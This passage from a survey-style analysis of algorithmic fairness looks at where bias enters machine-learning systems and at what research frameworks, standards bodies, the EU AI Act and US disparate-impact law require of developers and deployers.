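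The survey's searches favoured computer science. Economists, lawyers and health researchers produced much of the evidence on police records, judges and medical testing, and the survey probably missed their work unless it was widely cited. The survey therefore describes the fairness research that developers are most likely to come across, rather than everything known about these stages.

An investigation of the online lender Upstart illustrates the drawback of looking for a fairer model at only one stage of the life cycle. Under an agreement made in 2020, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax tested whether the company's model disadvantaged Black applicants, and found that it did. The investigators then looked for a less discriminatory model that would perform about as well. They rejected standard fairness techniques, partly because using race to adjust a model could create legal risks,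 and instead tried different combinations of input features. They found an alternative that was less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate, and by then Upstart had already updated its model.

Black and colleagues think a search across all the stages might have found a better alternative sooner. That is plausible, since changing the hospital algorithm's target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those at highest risk. But nobody has tested this by running the wider search on Upstart's model.

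### Whether people can use the frameworks

People who know the stages may still be unable to find the source of a problem. Black and colleagues describe an exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how choices at each stage can cause harm, the students formed small teams and chose a field such as lending, child welfare or organ transplants. They had 30 minutes to describe the prediction task, the harm, its likely causes and possible remedies.

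Many had trouble with the first step. Some members of the transplant team thought the model should decide who ought to receive an organ, while others thought it should predict who would receive one at a given hospital. A model can learn to make that prediction from records, but deciding who ought to receive an organ is a moral and medical judgment.

The students also struggled to connect harms with causes. The child welfare team was concerned about harm to Black communities and blamed a form that recorded race only as White, Black or Other. Black and colleagues saw no plausible way for such broad categories to produce the disparity. The team proposed choosing training cases at random, which would reproduce any flaws in the county's records. Other teams blamed "biased data" and suggested collecting more data, or recommended human oversight without considering what the humans would do.

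The exercise was done in a single class with little time and no comparison group, and the researchers judged for themselves which causes were plausible. It cannot show whether the students would have done worse without the lecture or better with a full day. But it shows that people with technical training can hear about every stage and still give the vague answers that Suresh and Guttag hoped to replace.

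Working developers report similar difficulties. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries. Some initially confused fairness with accuracy. The practitioners' methods were inconsistent, and they often prioritized model performance, deadlines and missing features over fairness. Early in a project, they mostly raised concerns about data, such as unbalanced samples, poor labels and gaps in coverage. The sample is too small to compare countries or industries. Participants may also have described their own work too favorably, in which case fairness may get even less attention than they reported.

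A focus on data can miss the discrimination behind a feature that seems legitimate. In their introduction, Boufaied and colleagues classify race and gender as sensitive features in a loan system, and credit score and annual income as legitimate ones because they are objective and relevant to the task. But in Hellman's example, Darnell's low income is both relevant to repayment and a result of discrimination. A developer who sorts features into sensitive and legitimate ones has no place to record both facts.

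*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from fields such as law, sociology and anthropology. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes results. Nineteen also treated it as a formal property of the system, and 19 considered how decisions are made. The papers from the human sciences emphasized history, structural inequality and power more than the reviews did.

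The contrast is probably real, but the way the papers were selected exaggerates it. Papers could qualify for the second group by criticising engineers' approaches to fair technology, so the group was almost certain to include disagreement with engineers. The engineering group contained only reviews that discussed definitions of fairness, which may have favoured formal definitions. The two studies also share an author, so they are not fully independent evidence about the profession.

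### Five abstraction traps

Software engineers routinely ignore details that do not affect their task, a practice called abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that abstraction causes trouble when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of a whole employment or justice system, not of the software inside it. They describe five "traps".

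The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a tool recommends jail for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow 27 of the 30 recommendations in one group and 21 in the other, and release everyone else, so the detention rates are 27 and 21 percent. The developer's guarantee of equal recommendations still holds, but it does not cover the decision that matters to defendants. Suresh and Guttag cite this trap in their account of deployment bias.

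A team falls into the portability trap when it moves a tool to a setting where the tool's assumptions no longer hold. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French lighting equipment and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people would pay for electricity. Courts in two counties can differ in similar ways, even if the software receives the same kind of data from both.

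People fall into the formalism trap when they substitute a mathematical definition for a concept, such as fairness, that also depends on procedure, context and public argument. For example, firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be lawful. The outcome is the same in both cases, so measuring only outcomes cannot reveal the difference.

The ripple effect trap is the failure to see how a new tool changes the people and institutions around it. For example, a sentencing score estimates how dangerous someone might be. Courts also punish people to deter crime or rehabilitate offenders, but seeing the score may lead judges to give more weight to protecting the public from dangerous people. An organisation can also use a new tool to strengthen the position of those who already have power.

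The solutionism trap is the assumption that the best answer must involve technology. Selbst and colleagues point out that fairness researchers usually start with a model and then account for more and more of its surroundings. However much they include, they never ask whether anyone should build the model. Selbst and colleagues say more modelling will not help when people still disagree about what is fair and their views keep changing, or when the social system is too complex to represent with the information available.

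This paper is conceptual, so it does not measure how often teams fall into these traps or test whether avoiding them leads to better decisions. The evidence from Kentucky and Allegheny County supports the warning about framing, since in both places the racial gap in decisions differed from the gap in recommendations. The solutionism trap is harder to test because it concerns projects that someone might have turned down.

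### When a missing cause looks like an unimportant one

Whatever a framework leaves out can seem unimportant. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in causal models of fairness, which are diagrams of how a trait such as race might affect an outcome such as pay. An analyst may use one to decide whether a disparity comes from discrimination or from a legitimate difference. Every such diagram omits something, and it is a mistake to treat an omitted cause as if it had no effect.

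Suppose one group earns less than another, but people with the same education earn the same in both groups. An analyst using a diagram that includes education but not school funding will attribute the pay gap to individual qualifications. If the lower-paid group went to worse-funded schools, that explanation leaves out an important part of the cause. The analyst may report that the gap is fair, even though the data contain no information about the schools.

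Zanna and colleagues applied three standard methods for learning causal diagrams to the Adult dataset, which is widely used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. One method's diagram showed sex affecting pay both directly and through marital status and working hours. Another showed a direct effect of sex but no path from race to pay. The third showed a definite path to pay only from marital status, and left the effects of race, sex and age unresolved. An auditor who ran only the second method might have concluded that race did not affect pay.

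They propose a form called a "Causal Card", on which analysts record their assumptions, known omissions and the results of alternative models. Analysts then label each claim as stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. The example shows convincingly that the choice of method can change the conclusion. No organisation used the card in the study, so the study does not show whether it would help auditors make better decisions.

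Life-cycle frameworks are lists rather than causal models, so the argument applies to them only by analogy. Still, a team that has checked all seven of Suresh and Guttag's sources of harm could easily conclude that its system is fair, even if nobody has asked whether the agency should score people at all.

### Should a framework stop at what developers can change?

There is a good case for a limited framework. A software team at a bank cannot repair underfunded schools, and a category the team cannot act on may only add paperwork. A team with a deadline is also less likely to use a longer list well, and the students in Black and colleagues' exercise already found seven stages difficult. A broader framework might also let developers blame society for faults they could have fixed. Even Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can design for every social circumstance. They recommend drawing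 the boundary to include at least one technical element and one social element, such as a model and the judges who use it.

This argument justifies leaving out school funding, but it does not explain why Suresh and Guttag drew the boundary where they did. Their list includes historical bias, though a development team can do little to change its origins. It omits the choice of problem, which a team can sometimes largely control, as at the car-loan company.

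In many organisations, managers choose the problem before developers get involved. A framework for developers can then reasonably take that choice as given, but a framework for a system's whole life cycle cannot. It is more useful to limit a life-cycle framework to what the organisation responsible for the system can change. For example, a bank can decide what happens to applicants with high scores, even though it cannot undo discrimination by other employers.

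*Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020), which draws on a tradition of designing technology around human values, goes further. It concludes that people have a collective duty to address the social origins of bias as well as the bias in software. Legislators and voters share that duty, so it does not imply that every project team needs a plan for housing or schools. But an organisation that knows about the social conditions behind a bias can at least record them and tell those with the power to act, and it should not describe those conditions as a neutral starting point.

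### Whether anyone has tested the newer proposals

Recent frameworks add the missing early stages. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-phase life cycle that starts with "co-framing". Before anyone chooses data or a model, the organisation meets people the system is likely to affect. Together they agree on a definition of the problem, a first list of risks and a plan for further participation. They also look for similar systems that have failed elsewhere. In later phases, citizens take part in design, testing and maintenance, and a citizens' assembly could recommend suspending or withdrawing the system.

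Mushkani and colleagues developed this proposal from a literature review and four three-hour workshops in Montreal in 2024. The 20 participants were nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil society advocates. No lay citizens took part, which is a serious weakness in a proposal to give them more power. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that nobody has yet evaluated the life cycle's cost, feasibility or effects. Cost seems important, as one participant said monthly meetings would work only if the budget paid for community members' childcare and travel.

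Lockwood's *Equity Bias* (2026) starts with a stage called "Equity Archaeology", in which developers ask whose knowledge influenced the data and goals, who decided what would count as success, and whose experience is missing. A team building a pain management tool might find that most of the research behind it was on men. Affected people then help design the system and continue to review it once it is in use.

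Lockwood argues that early work of this kind saves money by preventing failures. The main example is the algorithm that predicted British school-leavers' exam results during the COVID-19 pandemic. It downgraded students from lower-income schools, and officials abandoned it after protests. The case shows that a hurried project can be expensive, but not that Equity Archaeology would have found the fault or that ministers would have listened. Lockwood's longer examples, on disease surveillance and defence, illustrate how an organisation might use the framework, but Lockwood leaves empirical testing to later research.

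Tools for the early stages of older frameworks have also had little evaluation in practice. Black and colleagues found guides for deciding whether a project is viable, including Wang and colleagues' list of flaws in predictive optimization, but no practical evaluation of any of them. Black and colleagues also introduced "Pipeline Cards", on which a team documents its choices at each stage, and were still testing them with students and practitioners in 2023. Datasheets, a better-known form for describing how a dataset was created, had received some preliminary evaluation, but not while a team was building a real system.

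The Los Angeles housing project comes closer to testing early participation in practice, but the researchers had no similar project without community partners to compare it with.

Researchers could adapt the classroom exercise into a quick first test. They could give every team the same project with a known fault, such as a target that measures spending instead of need, and randomly assign half of them a framework that begins with the system's purpose. Comparing how many teams in each group found the fault would show whether the extra stage helps people notice problems. Learning whether it changes what institutions do would take longer, because researchers would have to follow real projects and record how often an organisation chose a different target, changed its response to a high score or decided not to build the system.

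## What standards and laws require developers to examine

Research frameworks are voluntary, but an organisation must follow the laws that apply to it, and its customers may expect it to follow published standards. Most of these laws and standards concern data and testing, and very few require anyone to justify the target variable or the decision to build a system.

### Voluntary guidance and standards

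Special Publication 1270, the NIST guidance by Schwartz and colleagues, covers institutions more fully than most official documents. It divides bias into three categories, which NIST explains in a summary. Systemic bias comes from how institutions operate. Human bias arises when people fill gaps in their information with assumptions, such as treating someone as a likely suspect because of where they live. Statistical or computational bias comes from data and software, such as a dataset with too few people from one ethnic group. The hospital algorithm that predicted spending had little statistical bias, since it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but it reproduced a systemic bias in access to care.

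NIST (2022) warns that, from the start of a project, biased assumptions can affect which data a team uses, which models it develops, and whether it decides it needs AI at all. It also warns against assuming that human control or awareness will remove bias. This guidance is voluntary. FedScoop reported at the time that technology experts wanted more research on human and societal sources of bias before the government set a standard.

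NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is also voluntary. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* lists its four functions as governing, mapping, measuring and managing. Mapping means describing a system's purpose, setting and likely effects. Teams are then supposed to make a "go/no-go" decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system, which makes this one of the few official documents that treat not building as a normal outcome.

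In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects, from its *AI Risk Management Framework*. According to RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), the framework's four functions will remain. In August 2026 NIST's web page for the framework still described the revision as in progress. A team could do the mapping step without those references, but it might have less reason to ask how an institution has treated particular groups.

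Two technical documents on bias come from ISO and the IEC, international bodies that set standards across many industries. European standards bodies have adopted both. The scope of CEN/CENELEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023) includes every stage of the life cycle, though the stages it names begin with data collection. CEN/CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) describes techniques for reducing bias. *Standardised bias?* points out that these are technical recommendations or specifications, not full standards.

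The engineers' association IEEE has issued a full standard, IEEE 7003-2024, which includes guidance on choosing test data, setting the limits within which a system should operate, and preventing users from misreading its output (IEEE, 2024). A clinic could use those limits to check whether a model built for a large hospital suits its own patients and staffing. Like the ISO and IEC documents, the standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

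A European standard now in draft could have more legal weight, because a company that follows an officially recognised standard can be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) gives the draft's scope, which includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". That wording could leave out a badly chosen target. If a vendor specifies a model that predicts medical spending, and the model does so equally well for every group, the vendor may see no unwanted bias to correct. The problem would become visible if the specification required the model to find the sickest patients.

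### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train and test these systems.

Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must have suitable practices for handling data. These practices must cover several of the routes by which institutional inequality enters a system:

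| What providers must address | Example of a problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The origin of the data and the original purpose of collecting it | A child welfare model relies on records from public clinics |
| Assumptions about what the data measure | A hospital uses spending to represent illness |
| Labelling and other preparation | A dataset lists untested patients as healthy |
| Gaps in the data | A lender has little information on people with thin credit files |
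| Biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs | Police patrols produce the records that direct later patrols |

The data must also be relevant to the system's purpose, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Providers must consider where and in what setting customers will use the system. If a high-risk system does not learn from data, these requirements apply only to the data used to test it. Even if the bank account checks in South Africa's grant system counted as AI, Article 10 would therefore require less scrutiny of them than of a trained model.

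Under the European Commission's *Annex IV*, providers' technical documentation must include the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The last item normally includes the target variable. A regulator who read that a hospital model predicted spending would know to ask whether spending reflects illness equally well in every group.

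However, a provider can describe its target without comparing it with others. Article 10 does not explicitly require a vendor to train a second model on chronic illness and report who would gain or lose. The article also helps less when the data accurately measure the wrong thing, as with the overclaimed credits in the tax-audit study. A provider could correctly state what those data measure without explaining why an agency should pursue that kind of error.

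### What it requires of the organisations that use AI

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that buys hiring software is generally exempt, although the software's provider must still meet the data requirements in Article 10.

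The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to describe how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system. It must also identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer then sends the results to the supervising authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change.

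If these rules had applied to Amsterdam's Smart Check, the city would have had to consider how wrongful investigations might affect different groups of welfare applicants. It would not have had to explain why it was predicting which applications to investigate instead of paying staff to help people apply. The Act's introductory text suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, but does not require it. A city could therefore still involve a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council late or not at all.

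The EU's general data protection law comes closer to requiring a reason for building the system. Since 2018 it has required organisations to carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in ways that are likely to put people's rights at high risk. They must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. If staff could achieve the same purpose without scoring anyone, the organisation has a reason to reject the model. But the organisation defines the purpose, and a city that describes it as "finding incorrect applications" will reach a different answer from one that describes it as "keeping people out of debt".

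### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Most of these duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Wider permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 10 and 27 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
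| Article 10 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

No provider or deployer therefore has to comply with Article 10 or 27 yet, and some will never have to for their existing systems. If a private bank starts using a credit model before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the high-risk rules will not apply to that model. Banks will probably update their models eventually, but the exemption gives them a reason to delay major changes.

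The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance were late, which had made the rules more burdensome than expected. This explanation is reasonable, since companies would otherwise have had to comply before they knew what regulators would accept. The delay also means that people applying for jobs or benefits must wait longer for protection.

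To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, an organisation needs information on ethnicity, which EU law generally restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The amendment's new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or no longer has grounds to keep them.

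Article 4a does not require deployers or developers of lower-risk systems to look for bias. It also prohibits other parties from accessing the sensitive data, so outside researchers would probably have to rely on the organisation's own results. The revised Article 27 adds no questions about the system's purpose. It lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment, which saves work but may carry over a narrow description of what the system is for.

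### How American law can reach a target or a feature

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 10, but disparate-impact law can make an organisation defend its choice of target or features after someone complains. A case usually has three steps. First, the challenger must show that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. Second, the organisation must show that the rule serves a legitimate need. Third, if the organisation succeeds, the challenger can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another rule that would meet the same need with less harm.

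NIST reports that federal appeals courts are split on whether challengers must prove that a gap between groups is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant. For example, suppose a company approves 50 percent of 10,000 white applicants and 48 percent of 10,000 Black applicants. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but the second rate is 96 percent of the first, well above the four-fifths guideline. At a smaller company with 20 applicants in each group, rates of 50 and 30 percent would fall far below that guideline, but chance could easily explain the difference.

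The less discriminatory alternative can be a model with a different target. In the hospital study, predicting chronic illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. A hospital defending the original model could object that the new one found fewer patients with expensive care. The hospital would then have to state and defend the programme's purpose, because the case would depend on whether it was meant to find the sickest patients or those whose care costs the most.

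Civil rights advocates were concerned about Upstart's use of educational information, such as the name of an applicant's college, in its lending model. Investigators reviewing the model looked for a less discriminatory set of features. Black and colleagues point out that the investigators used race to compare models, but the models did not use it to make predictions.

It was unclear how much accuracy the law would require a lender to give up. The investigators argued that their alternative lost little enough to count as equivalent to Upstart's model, but no settled rule defined equivalence. An invented example shows why this matters. A lender makes 800 loans to 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants:

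| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio of approval rates | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses college and job title | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 40 |
| Leaves out college | 465 | 335 | 0.72 | 41 |
| Leaves out college and job title | 440 | 360 | 0.82 | 48 |

Most people would probably accept the second model's one extra default. The third model leads to eight more defaults than the first, a 20 percent increase, and a court might accept the lender's argument that it no longer meets the business need. Without an agreed limit on extra defaults, the lender and the challenger can both cite the same table to support their case.

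Comparing groups can also miss discrimination against disabled people. An online test might screen out a qualified applicant because of a disability even if disabled applicants as a whole pass at the same rate as others. As NIST notes, equal results between groups do not remove an employer's duty to provide reasonable accommodation, such as a different form of the test.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and review their regulations. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision, so its effect depends on who can enforce each law.

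The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's July 2026 credit regulation, which dropped disparate impact, is being challenged in court. The underlying statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. KPMG (2026) reports that the bureau concluded these words do not refer to the effects of an action. Winthrop & Weinstine add that the bureau relied partly on the fact that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims.

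The same regulation puts new limits on special credit programmes, through which lenders can offer loans to groups that have had poor access to credit. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the regulation practically eliminates for-profit programmes of this kind. If so, lenders have less reason to look for a racial disparity and fewer ways to respond to one.

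Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that law. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its own disparate-impact regulation and leave the details to the courts, but it cannot reverse the 2015 decision. The federal retreat from disparate impact therefore matters most for credit unrelated to housing, such as car loans and the personal loans that Upstart arranges. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment discrimination law in 1991, and workers can sue even if federal officials do not.

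Organisations that receive federal money, including most hospitals and police forces, come under a different civil rights law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under its disparate-impact regulations, so enforcement depends on federal agencies. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for the organisations it funds. The department is now much less likely to act against a police force that uses a model trained on biased patrol records unless someone can prove intentional discrimination.

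From May 2025, a regulation under the Affordable Care Act required hospitals and insurers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule could cover a kidney test that adjusts its result for race. It would not necessarily have led a hospital to identify the algorithm that predicted spending, which did not use race.

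### State laws

Several states have kept or strengthened their own rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. California's regulations on automated employment decisions took effect in October 2025. They treat an employer's efforts to test for bias as relevant evidence if a worker brings a claim. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated tools in housing, lending and employment.

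A Massachusetts case shows that states can also challenge a model's use of a particular feature. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the state attorney general's claims about its lending practices. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Earnest could have justified using the feature.

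These rules mostly work through complaints and investigations. Those in Illinois, California and New Jersey don't require a company to justify its target variable before it uses a model. An applicant is unlikely to challenge a lender's use of the default rate at her college if she never learns about it.

### The dispute over disparate impact

Supporters of disparate-impact law argue that it exposes rules that harm people for no good reason, such as Duke Power's diploma requirement. The argument applies strongly to machine learning, because a developer may not know why a feature disadvantages a group. If challengers had to prove intent, many harmful choices would be almost impossible to contest.

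Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that it pushes organisations to balance groups by race. An employer may find it cheaper to adjust its results until they look acceptable than to pay experts to defend a useful test. The April 2025 order makes this argument, and the Supreme Court gave a similar warning when it allowed disparate-impact claims in housing. The court said that challengers cannot rely on a statistical disparity alone and must identify a policy that caused it.

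In 2004, New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion and officials feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. The case shows that the law limits racial balancing, but also that pressure to avoid a lawsuit can lead an organisation to break the law while trying to comply with it. It does not show how often employers react this way.

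The search for a less discriminatory model falls between the two positions. In the loan example, leaving out an applicant's college leads to 35 more approvals for Black applicants and 35 fewer for white applicants. The model never uses race, but the lender chooses it partly because of its racial effect. Supporters can reply that the lender gives up almost no accuracy, so it could barely justify the advantage held by the applicants who lose out. That reply is weaker for the model that also leaves out job titles, since it results in eight more defaults than the original model.
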